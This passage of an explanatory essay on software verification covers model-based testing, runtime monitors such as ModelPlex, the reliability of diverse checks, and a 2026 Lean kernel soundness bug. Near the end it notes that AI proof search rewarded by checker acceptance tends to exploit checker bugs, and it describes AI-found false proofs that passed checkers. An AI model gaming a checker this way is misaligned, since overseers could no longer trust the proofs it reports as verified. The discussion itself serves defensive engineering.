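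In theory this method covers every path and can show that a safety property of the model also holds for the code. But to make it run, the researchers tracked only variables named in the property, and for the FTP server they excluded commands that change files. They describe their implementation as a tool for finding bugs, not for verification.

### Why some projects succeeded

The failed MongoDB experiment is often put down to a model that was too abstract. But ShardStore's models are only about 1% of the size of the code, and they worked:

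| Project | Lines of model | Lines of code modelled | What engineers compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB server | 345 | tens of thousands | internal states of the servers |
| Realm Sync | 795 | about 1,000 | results of merging |
| CCF protocol | 1,134 | 2,174 | messages and changes of state |
| ShardStore | 450 | 44,048 | results of each operation |
| Cedar | 1,673 | 11,579 | answers to requests |

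Where a model is abstract seems to matter more than how abstract it is. A lookup table leaves out everything about how ShardStore stores data, but it accepts the same operations as the real index and should give the same answers, so the test can compare answers without examining the index's internals. MongoDB's model simplified the events that the engineers were trying to compare. CCF's engineers also compared internal events, so their model had to be about half as long as the code.

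Most of the successful models were written or rewritten to be compared with the code. Cedar's team wanted a model that could run and covered as many features as possible. The CCF model began as an adaptation of someone else's Raft model, and the team changed it until it matched the code. MongoDB's engineers had written their model to explain a design, and they ran out of time to make it match the code. CCF had other advantages, including less code and better tools. Markus Kuppe, one of the paper's main contributors, had helped the MongoDB team with the TLA+ model checker in 2020, and the CCF project added trace-checking features to it.

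All these accounts come from the people who did the work, and companies have little reason to publish failures, so the published success rate is probably higher than the real one.

The projects' advice differs least on upkeep. ShardStore's formal methods experts first wrote models in special modelling languages, but switched to Rust, the language of the production code, after talking to the engineers about who would maintain the models. The engineers also use the models as stand-ins for real components in ordinary tests, so they have a reason to update the models when the code changes. CCF runs its checks in continuous integration, and Cedar's team tests daily. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) cites several changes that Cedar's developers made to their specification and test code in 2026.

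By 2021, people without previous experience of formal methods had been the last to edit 18% of ShardStore's model and test code. According to slides for a talk on *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, a third of the engineers had written models or checks of their own. Three experts had built the first version, two of them working full-time for nine months. The figures therefore show that ordinary engineers can maintain and extend such models, but not that they could have started without help.

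## Checking the model's assumptions against the world

A program can match its model in every test and still fail because the model is wrong about the hardware, the network or the road. *Igloo* (Sprenger, Klenze and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for proving distributed systems correct down to the code, provided the real environment conforms to the environment model. Engineers still have to check whether it does. They can test the environment part of a model before deployment and use a program to monitor for signs of a failed assumption afterwards.

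### Testing a processor specification

The machine-code proofs for seL4 and xv6 rely on a model of the processor's instructions. Arm's *How can you trust formally verified software?* (2017) lists such specifications as part of the trusted computing base.

Arm designs the processors in most phones and describes their behaviour in a long reference manual. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) reports on a five-year project to generate an executable specification from the same material as the manual. Engineers can run this specification like a program and compare its results with those from another source.

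In one sense the specification can't be wrong, because Arm decides what an Arm processor should do. Slides from ARM Research (2016) call it "correct by definition", but then ask whether it matches the behaviour of all Arm processors. Reid and his colleagues used three methods to answer that second question:

- *Running Arm's own tests.* Arm has a conformance suite that it uses to sign off new processors. The team ran the specification itself on these tests. ARM Research (2017) gives the size of the v8-A specification as 43,000 lines, and that of the test run as 11,000 programs and 2 billion instructions. When a test fails, either the specification or the test is wrong.
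- *Comparing it with processor designs.* A tool translates the specification into Verilog, a language for designing hardware. A model checker then looks for cases in which a processor's design does something else.
- *Checking it against a second specification.* For v8-M, which covers small processors in embedded devices, Reid wrote a much shorter list of properties that the architecture is supposed to guarantee. Processor designers could review this list without being experts in formal verification. As Reid (2018) shows in slides on the method, an automatic solver then checked whether the detailed specification has these properties.

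The v8-M specification had already been tested extensively, but the third method found another twelve bugs, two of which affected security. A conformance test can only show that the specification and the processors agree. If the architecture has a security hole, both will have it and the test will pass, so somebody has to state separately what the architecture is supposed to do.

The comparisons also exposed bugs in what the team compared the specification with. This gives other engineers at Arm a reason to help keep the specification accurate. Reid advises giving every specification several uses, because each group of users will notice different mistakes.

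A Verilog design is still a description of a chip and may leave out faults in the physical chip. Brian Campbell and Ian Stark tested a model of the small Cortex-M0 processor against real chips from several manufacturers as part of REMS, a research project based at Cambridge University. They chose instructions at random and used a solver to find starting states in which the chip could run them.

### An emulator with the same mistake

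Arm can compare its specification with the processor designs and tests it owns. A business that depends on another company's online service can usually check its model only against the documentation and whatever it can learn by sending requests.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes an audit of the payment software at a restaurant in Kirkland, Washington. Dubray owns both the restaurant and the software. Claude models wrote the payment code, built the formal models and did most of the auditing. The till, the card terminal and the servers of the payment company, Finix, have to agree on each payment. The till has no direct connection to the terminal and polls Finix every two seconds for the payment's status.

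The TLA+ model has 157 lines for the till's decisions and 373 lines for its surroundings. The surroundings include lost requests, lost replies and customers who tap their card just as a member of staff cancels. With only these ordinary troubles, the model checker found no violation. Dubray then added five other kinds of trouble one at a time, and each led to a violation. The most serious one goes like this:

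1. The till asks Finix to create a charge, and a member of staff cancels while the request is still on its way.
2. The cancel command finds nothing to cancel.
3. Finix creates the charge and the customer taps their card.
4. Finix takes the money, but the till shows the order as cancelled and keeps no record that would lead anyone to the charge.

Such a result is only as believable as the 373 lines' description of the real surroundings. The part about the till's decisions passed a strong check by reproducing all 101 steps that Dubray recorded from the running program. He had no equivalent check for the surroundings, so he relied on weaker evidence. Each step in the model cites the lines of code it is based on. Three of the predicted faults, including the one above, also occurred when he ran the real code. After he fixed the code, the old model differed from it on exactly the six recorded steps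 that the fix should have changed.

He also looked for what the model had left out. For each connection between the systems, he listed what could go wrong (a lost request, a lost reply, a duplicate, an out-of-date reply, an error), and he also listed a crash between any two steps. The model had not covered crashes, out-of-date replies or second attempts at a payment. When he added second attempts to the model, the model checker found a way for a customer to pay twice.

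All the recorded runs used an emulator, a program that imitates Finix. It came from the same repository as the payment code, and the same person and AI models had written it. Dubray finally tried Finix's sandbox, which is the company's own test version of its service. He created a charge and sent the same request again with the same identifying key, as the till does when a reply gets lost. Finix refused the duplicate with error code 422, as expected, but the reply had a different layout:

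| | Where the reply gives the number of the existing charge |
|---|---|
| Payment code and emulator | in a field called `errors[0].transfer` |
| Finix sandbox | in a link called `_links.transfer.href`, and in the text of the message |

The payment code therefore didn't recognise the reply as a duplicate, so its steps for handling duplicates could never run. The model predicted a lost charge during those steps, which can't happen with the real service. It also missed a real fault, in which a payment that had gone through would be left waiting for verification instead of being recorded at once. The general error handling kept a record of the charge, so the money wasn't lost.

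The experiment was a single probe of one version of the service, without a physical card, and the sandbox may differ from the live service. But anyone can repeat it, and in two requests it revealed a misunderstanding of Finix that testing against the emulator could not have revealed, because the model, the code and the emulator all contained it. I would send a few such requests before building the model.

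### How ModelPlex works

No test before deployment can show that a car's brakes will still work in three years. For assumptions like this, engineers use a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system as it runs and reports any behaviour the model doesn't allow. Deciding what the monitor should check is hard. If the safety property is that the car must not hit anything, checking that property is easy but useless, because the monitor would detect a violation only when the car crashes.

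Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the condition from the model by proof. Their method has these steps:

1. Engineers prove a safety theorem of the form A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S about a model of the controller and the physics.
2. They then take two successive observations of the system, *x* and *x*⁺, and ask whether the model could have got from the first to the second. In their logic this is ⟨ctrl; plant⟩ (*x* = *x*⁺). Square brackets mean "after every run", and angle brackets mean "after at least one run".
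3. A theorem prover tries to prove that formula. It can't finish, since the answer depends on the observations, but it can remove the loops and differential equations. The part that remains unproved is ordinary arithmetic on *x* and *x*⁺, and this is the monitor condition.
4. While the system runs, the monitor puts each new pair of observations into the condition.
5. If the condition is false, a fallback takes over, such as an emergency brake.

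Their running example is a water tank with level *x* and maximum level *m*. At least every ε seconds the controller chooses a flow *f* into or out of the tank, and *t* is the time since its last choice. The derived condition is

> −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
>
> x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
>
> 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

The first line is false if the controller chose a flow that could overfill the tank before it next ran. The second is false if the level didn't change as the flow implies, perhaps because of a leak or a stuck valve. The third is false if the controller was late. A person could have written this condition by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out that such details are easy to get wrong. For example, someone might wrongly require *t*⁺ = 0 because the model sets *t* to zero in each round, although time has passed by the next observation.

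ModelPlex uses three monitors. A *controller monitor* checks each decision before it reaches the valves or brakes, and replaces it if it is forbidden. A *model monitor* checks afterwards whether the physical world responded as the model predicted. A *prediction monitor* checks, before a decision takes effect, whether it would still be safe if the physics departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

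### A car with weak brakes

Suppose a driverless car travels at speed *v* towards an obstacle at distance *d*. Every 0.1 seconds its controller chooses to hold the speed or to brake. According to the model, the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second (8 m/s²), so it needs *v*²/16 metres to stop. The controller may hold the speed only if the car could still stop after another 0.1 seconds:

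> d ≥ 0.1v + v²/16

At 20 m/s this comes to 2 + 25 = 27 metres. For 0.1 seconds of braking, the model monitor's condition is

> v⁺ = v − 0.8 and d⁺ = d − 0.1v + 0.04

The brakes are worn, however, and slow the car at only 5 m/s². The controller starts to brake 27 metres from the obstacle. In the model, the car stops after 25 metres, but the real car would need 40 metres and would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s.

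After 0.1 seconds the speed should be 19.2 m/s, but it is 19.5 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. (The distance is only 1.5 centimetres off, which few sensors would notice.) The obstacle is now 25.0 metres away, and to stop in time the car has to slow down by

> 19.5² / (2 × 25.0) ≈ 7.6 m/s²

The ordinary brakes can't do this, so using them as the fallback would be pointless. Suppose instead that the car has a separate emergency brake that slows it by 8 m/s². Whether it works in time depends on how quickly it engages:

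| Delay between alarm and emergency brake | Speed when it engages | Distance left | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19.5 m/s | 25.0 m | 23.8 m | stops with 1.3 m to spare |
| 0.1 s | 19.0 m/s | 23.1 m | 22.6 m | stops with 0.5 m to spare |
| 0.2 s | 18.5 m/s | 21.2 m | 21.4 m | hits the obstacle at 1.6 m/s |

The car was also lucky that the controller braked at 27 metres, because the model allows it to hold its speed once more and start braking at 25. The alarm would then have come with 23.0 metres left, when even an immediate emergency stop needs 23.8. The verified controller reserves no distance for a fallback that starts only after someone notices the weak brakes.

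A prediction monitor solves this if engineers have programmed it to allow for braking anywhere from 5 to 8 m/s². At 25 metres, it calculates that in the worst case the car will be travelling at 19.5 m/s with 23.0 metres left after the next 0.1 seconds. That is too close to wait, so it applies the emergency brake immediately, and the car stops in exactly 25 metres. In practice, engineers would want a larger margin. But if the car is slow to stop because the road is icy, the emergency brake will probably be weak too, and the car may not stop in time even if the alarm is correct.

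### Inexact sensors

The discussion so far assumes a perfect speed sensor. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors whose readings may be off by up to a known amount Δ. The monitor checks whether at least one set of true values within Δ of the readings would fit the model.

If the car's sensor may be off by 0.2 m/s, a reading of 20.0 means the true speed is between 19.8 and 20.2. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the model predicts a true speed between 19.0 and 19.4, and a reading between 18.8 and 19.6. The actual reading of 19.5 passes. It is 0.3 higher than the model predicts from the previous reading alone. If this happens at every step, a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings will never raise an alarm, because it allows a difference of 0.4. Over *n* steps, the unnoticed error can grow to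 2Δ(*n* + 1), where Δ is the maximum sensor error. After one second, or ten steps, that is 4.4 m/s.

The solution in the paper is to carry forward what earlier readings have already ruled out:

| Time | Reading | Allowed by the previous reading alone | Allowed by all earlier readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19.5 | 18.8 to 19.6 | 18.8 to 19.6 |
| 0.2 s | 19.0 | 18.3 to 19.1 | 18.3 to 18.8 |

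After the first step, the true speed must be at most 19.4 to fit the model and at least 19.3 to fit the reading. This narrow range gives the tighter limits in the last column, and the second reading falls outside them. The alarm comes 0.1 seconds later than it would with a perfect sensor, which still leaves half a metre if the emergency brake engages immediately.

### What ModelPlex guarantees

The main theorem about the model monitor guarantees that the system satisfies S at the latest observation if the safety theorem holds for the model, the system started in a state that satisfies A, and every pair of successive observations so far has passed the monitor. This guarantee covers one run up to the present. The theorem about the controller monitor guarantees that a decision passing that monitor keeps the system safe until the next decision, provided that the physics follows the model.

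Both theorems, and any safety that the fallback adds, depend on further assumptions:

- *Sensors.* Each reading must be within the stated error. A broken sensor that happens to report what the model predicts will hide the problem, so Mitsch and Platzer leave it to other software to detect broken sensors by comparing several of them.
- *Sampling.* The monitor must run at least every ε seconds. It sees nothing between two observations, so the guarantee covers those moments only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model.
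- *Fallback.* If the controller makes a forbidden decision, the monitor can discard it before it has any effect, and the 2018 paper proves that this keeps the system safe. If the physics departs from the model, the damage has begun before any sensor shows it. The recovery theorem for this case supposes that the fallback steps in at the start of the deviation and that the physics follows the model from then on. The worn brakes satisfy neither condition, which is why the example needed its own calculation.
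- *The monitor's own program.* Computers round decimal numbers, so a monitor could accept a value that is slightly too large. ModelPlex avoids this by calculating with a lower and an upper limit for each number. A later tool, VeriPhy, produces verified executable programs from verified models, and *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a verified proof checker that reduces what its users have to trust.

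Mitsch and Platzer also acknowledge that safety can't be guaranteed if the real system can deviate from the model without limit, and that the monitor can then only trigger the fallback as early as possible. They recommend revising a model if its monitor raises frequent alarms.

I find the theorems convincing, but there is less evidence of how the monitors perform in real use. The 2018 paper generates monitors for an aircraft, a water tank, a train, road traffic and a mobile robot, but runs only the first three, in simulation.

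### Watching unverified software

A verified program often runs alongside other programs, and the same approach works there. *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023) verifies a small web server that passes each request to an unverified handler. The proof assumes, among other things, that the handler opens files only from one folder. The paper's tool turns such assumptions into checks that run with the program.

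The tool runs some of these checks when the handler returns its answer, but others have to happen earlier. If the handler has already sent the password file over the network, a later check can't undo that. The tool therefore checks each file or network operation before the handler performs it, and blocks the forbidden ones. Andrici and colleagues prove that these checks are sufficient, though only for handlers written in a restricted part of the same language as the server.

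A monitor can block software operations, such as opening a file, but not physical processes, such as brake wear.

### Confidence from several monitors

For some assumptions, a monitor can at best give a probability that they hold, as when it judges from camera images whether the road is dry. Ruchkin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a way to combine these probabilities for systems controlled by neural networks. They first write a logical formula stating which assumptions are enough for the safety proof to apply. Next they build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it, so that when it reports 90%, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. Finally they combine the probabilities using a method suited to the formula, and prove limits on how far the combined probability can be off. In two case studies, the combined monitors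 were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

How the monitors should be combined depends on whether the assumptions tend to fail together. Suppose the proof for the car needs both good brakes, with a probability of 95%, and an accurate distance sensor, with a probability of 90%. If failures are independent, both assumptions hold with a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Without independence, the answer can be anywhere between 85% and 90%, which hardly matters. With ten assumptions at 95% each, it matters a lot:

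| How the ten assumptions fail | Probability that all ten hold |
|---|---|
| Never two at once | 50% |
| Independently | 60% |
| Always together | 95% |

Heavy rain can weaken the brakes and disrupt the distance sensor at the same time, so engineers can't assume that these problems occur independently. The cautious choice is to report the lowest figure, but people will soon ignore or switch off a monitor that reports 50% on an ordinary day.

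The combined figure is cautious in another way, because a car can be safe even when an assumption is false, as when its brakes are worn but the road is empty. But the calibration comes from past data, and a monitor that was right 90% of the time in summer may do much worse in the first snow. The figure also covers only the assumptions in the formula. If Dubray had given his payment system a monitor for every assumption he had written down, none would have checked the layout of Finix's reply.

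## When several checks are better than one

Proofs, conformance checks and monitors each miss some faults, so engineers usually want more than one of them. How much a second check adds depends on which faults it misses. In Dubray's payment system, for instance, the model, the code and the emulator all contained the same mistake. People who recommend extra checks often confuse three things:

- *Different checks* come from different people, tools or methods. This describes their origin and says nothing about what they miss.
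- *Statistically independent checks* both miss a fault with probability P(A misses) × P(B misses). Learning that A missed a fault then tells you nothing about whether B will.
- *Checks whose gaps do not overlap* have no fault that both miss.

Suppose a program has 100 faults and two checks each miss ten of them:

| How the checks are related | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Same gaps | 10 |
| Independent | 1 on average |
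| Gaps that don't overlap | 0 |

Two different checks can be anywhere in this table. Checks in the bottom row aren't independent, because if A misses a fault, B is certain to catch it. This kind of dependence is better than independence, so engineers who aim only for independent checks should aim higher.

### Slices with holes

The best-known picture of layered defences comes from a 2000 *British Medical Journal* article by the psychologist James Reason, which compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. The holes open, close and move about. Some are mistakes that people make on the spot, and others are conditions that lie dormant for years after a bad decision. Cryspen's list of slow modules that the verifier skips by default is a dormant hole.

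This popular picture is vague. Shappell and Wiegmann, who based a classification of aviation accidents on Reason's work, complained in 2000 that his theory never defines the holes. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, makes a deeper objection to accident models of this type. She argues that some accidents happen because of how the parts interact, even though every part works as designed. In the wet-runway example, the wheel sensors and the software both did what their designers intended, so it is hard to say which slice had the hole.

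Slices can also affect each other. A reviewer who knows that a proof exists may read the code less carefully, which opens a hole in the review. People who see the picture may also assume that the holes are scattered at random, so that a few more slices will make an accident practically impossible. Whether they are right is a question about probabilities that software reliability researchers have studied since the 1980s.

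### Easy and hard faults

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the basic model in 1985. They were interested in programs that fail on inputs, but the mathematics is the same for checks that miss faults. Let θ(x) be the probability that a check of a certain kind, say a test suite by a competent engineer, misses the fault x. The average of θ over all faults, E[θ], is the miss rate of a single check. Now let two engineers write test suites without talking to each other. Both suites miss x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all faults gives

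> P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all faults are equally hard to find. Two checks of the same kind therefore do worse than independent checks would whenever some faults are harder to find than others, even if their makers never communicated. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains why, using programs as the example. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

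In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to checks of two different kinds, with miss probabilities θ_A and θ_B:

> P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the faults that are hard for A to catch tend to be easy for B, and the pair then misses fewer faults than it would if the two checks failed independently.

For example, let 90% of faults be easy and 10% hard, as judged by how check A copes with them:

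| | Misses of easy faults | Misses of hard faults | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A | 1% | 91% | 10% |
| Check B | 11% | 1% | 10% |

Both checks miss 10% overall, so if they were independent, together they would miss 1%. The real figures are quite different:

> A with another check like A: 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 8.3%
>
> A with B: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.91 × 0.01 ≈ 0.19%

Another check like A finds only about a sixth of the faults A missed, while B finds 98% of them. But B misses eleven times as many everyday faults as A, so it looks like the weaker tool to anyone who tries both on those.

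The calculation multiplies the miss rates within each class, so it assumes nothing else makes the checks miss the same faults. If some hard faults are harder than others, two checks like A will do even worse than 8.3%. The formulas also describe averages over all the checks such engineers might have written, so a particular pair may do better or worse.

Random tests often miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. A proof handles rare and common inputs equally well, which is how Cedar's developers found a validator bug that millions of random tests had missed. But a proof misses whatever its model leaves out, such as the power cut at the ticket machine, which a few days of trial use may well expose. So a proof and a trial on the real machine resemble A and B more than two test suites do.

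Engineers can't find out how much two checks overlap by comparing the faults each has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and some software engineers estimate faults in the same way. If the checks find n₁ and n₂ faults, with *m* in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. If a program has 1,000 faults and two checks like A each find 900, with about 883 in common, together they find 917. The formula also gives 917, which suggests that hardly any faults are left, when there are still 83. The formula assumes that the checks are independent, and the evidence against that assumption is in the faults nobody has found. It is safer to insert known faults of many kinds and record which check misses which, although this covers only the kinds somebody thought of.

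### Twenty-seven versions of one program

These formulas show what happens if difficulty varies, but not how much it varies among real programs. The main evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and a voter picks the majority answer. Researchers proposed the method in the late 1970s and commonly assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

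Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers had removed ambiguities in the specification that an earlier project exposed, and they told the students not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from every version.

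Then they ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed if any of its 241 results differed. The versions were very good: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they often failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
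|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

At least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

The same counts show how well voting would have worked. There are 2,925 ways to choose three of the 27 versions. If the vote goes wrong whenever two or three of them fail, the averages are:

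| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version | about 700 |
| Three versions with a vote, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Three versions with a vote, as the programs really behaved | about 37 |

Voting reduced failures by a factor of 19, but someone who assumed independence would have expected the system to be more than thirty times as reliable as it was.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed the method with Liming Chen, and his colleagues objected to the result. They said that the students had worked without strict development rules and that the acceptance test was too light. These objections have some merit. More than half of the students who described their background had no degree yet, and most had worked with computers for only a few months. A version with the average failure rate also had an 87% chance of passing 200 tests. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply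 to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of the method's supporters of making inaccurate statements about their work. They claimed only that independence had failed for this particular problem, and they advised using N-version programming with care.

The critics' points affect how far the numbers apply elsewhere, but one good counterexample still shows that separate development doesn't guarantee independent failures. Knight and Leveson also cite an estimate that common faults had turned up in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe. Their students, too, gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

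In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind the shared failures. They concluded that minor changes, such as using a different programming language for each version, would not help much. Teams that change the tools but leave the problem the same are therefore likely to gain little from that diversity.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. If two programs may fail together at most once in a billion hours, observing one joint failure would take around 114,000 years on one machine.

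Cost used to keep N-version programming rare outside safety-critical work. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. But ten versions from one model have a single author, so there is less reason to expect them to fail independently than there is for versions written by 27 students.

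### A tested channel beside a proved one

Proof offers a way around the problem. In the early 1990s Littlewood helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Either of the system's two channels can shut the reactor down. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most one in a thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so someone might reasonably claim that its design had no faults.

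Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel in their sense never suffers a critical failure, however long it runs. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Their bound follows in four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
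2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so P(system fails) = P(A fails, B fails and B is imperfect).
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
4. Whether B is imperfect is settled before the demand arrives and has no influence on which demand it will be. If p_A is known, B's imperfection therefore tells us nothing more about whether A will fail this time, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

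> P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Step 4 wouldn't work if "B fails on this demand" replaced "B is imperfect", because B's failure suggests that the demand is difficult, and so A is more likely to fail too.

Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect. The system then fails on at most one demand in 100,000. If engineers had instead tested B and found that it fails on one demand in 100, they could not justify multiplying the two failure rates. They could safely claim only that the system fails no more often than A alone, which is one demand in 1,000.

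Evidence that p_B is small can include a formal specification that people have good reason to trust, a proof that the implementation meets it, and a clean record in testing. That evidence is hard to turn into a number. One can think of p_B as the share of imperfect programs among those that similar people might have produced for the same problem with the same methods, but nobody has a large collection of such programs to count. A proof alone shouldn't bring p_B close to zero, because the whole channel must be perfect, including unverified code like the shim layers of Verdi and Chapar.

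The bound depends on several other assumptions:

- *Either channel can make the system safe.* A reactor has a safe state, but an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.
- *The critical properties are the right ones.* Littlewood and Rushby take them from the safety analysis of the whole system, since detailed requirements are often wrong.
- *There is little machinery besides the two channels.* A faulty part that both rely on can defeat both. They mention an A330 that had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because of a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, and it illustrates how sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.
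- *False alarms are a separate matter.* Adding B makes it less likely that the system fails to act, but more likely that it acts without need. A monitor on an aircraft can do harm that way, so the paper analyses it separately.

In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them tend to go together. Imagine an assessor who is 90% sure that the hazard analysis is sound. If it is, she puts p_A at 0.0001 and p_B at 0.001. If it isn't, she puts them at 0.01 and 0.5. Her average for p_A is about 0.0011 and her average for p_B about 0.051, and these multiply to 0.000056. But the correct figure is the average of the products:

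> 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005

This is nine times as high. The cause is again a covariance, this time between two of her beliefs.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by putting the shared doubt into a third number, C, and assuming that the system always fails if that doubt is justified. If the remaining doubts about the two channels are independent, the bound becomes

> C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

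where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates for the case without the shared problem. With the earlier values of one in 1,000 and 1%, even a C of one in 10,000 raises the bound from 0.00001 to 0.00011. Nearly all of that comes from C. Once both channels are good, more work on either is worth less than another look at the specification and the environment assumptions they share. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) return to the problem of linked beliefs and relax the demand for perfection. In their version B may be "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate so low that a failure is very unlikely in the whole life of the system.

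### A false proof that passed two checkers

All these results are about demands that arrive at random. A case from July 2026 shows what can happen when a person or program searches for a demand on which everything fails.

Careful users of Lean run proofs through a second checker as well as its official kernel. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which everything follows, and reported the fault. Lean's developers had a repair ready within an hour.

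Their account of the incident, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes, traces it to two unrelated bugs:

- *In the official kernel.* Some data types contain themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. To process them, the kernel builds a helper type. If a parameter of the outer type wasn't used in any field, it vanished from the helper type, and the kernel never checked what the proof had put there.
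- *In nanoda.* It did check that position. But when an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type.

The official kernel skipped a position, and the false proof put an expression there that nanoda wrongly accepted. A proof that used only one of the bugs would have failed in the other checker.

An estimate based on ordinary faults would have missed this. Let q(x) be how often a flawed proof *x* turns up, and let a(x) and b(x) be 1 if the first and second checker accept it and 0 if they reject it. Then

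> P(both accept a flawed proof) = Σ q(x) a(x) b(x)

When flawed proofs come from people's mistakes, they vary enormously and hardly ever exploit two obscure bugs at once. If each of two checkers accepted only one such proof in 10,000, and their failures were independent, both would accept one in 100 million. That figure doesn't apply to someone who deliberately searches for a false proof that both checkers accept. Once they find one, they can submit it every time, and the probability that both accept it is 1.

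Even without malicious intent, a program that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof will tend to exploit the checker's bugs as well as find valid proofs. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that his proof appeared so soon after another user had reported the nanoda bug, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggests that both discoveries came when they did because models had become strong enough to find such bugs.

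A search also removes one of the two factors in Littlewood and Rushby's bound. If an attacker can always find a demand on which A fails, p_A is effectively 1 and the bound becomes p_B. The bound is still useful because no demand can fool a perfect B. That is a good reason to prove one checker correct, though the proof would need checking too.

The second checker still helped. Building the false proof took two bugs and a way to combine them, so repairing either bug was enough to block it. When the proof appeared, the current version of nanoda already rejected it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the fault could even get past comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The developers therefore urged people who check such proofs to update nanoda as well.

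More evidence followed in August, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three further routes to a proof of False. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes what each checker made of them:

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | accepts the false proof | rejects it |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | can accept a false proof on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | unaffected |
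| The kernel skipped a safeguard when it couldn't tell whether something was a proposition | accepts the false proof | accepts it |

Nanoda avoided the memory fault because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. Two out of three is a respectable result against an opponent trying to break the official kernel, though three cases are too few to estimate a success rate. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three need deliberately constructed input. They therefore hardly matter to people who check only proofs they wrote themselves.

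A third checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean instead of C++, but Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests proof checkers, describes it as derived from the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". It had inherited the July bug. Its gaps overlap heavily with the official kernel's, but they aren't the same. The developers believe it doesn't have the August fault that got past nanoda. If they are right, it would have been a more useful second checker than nanoda in that case.

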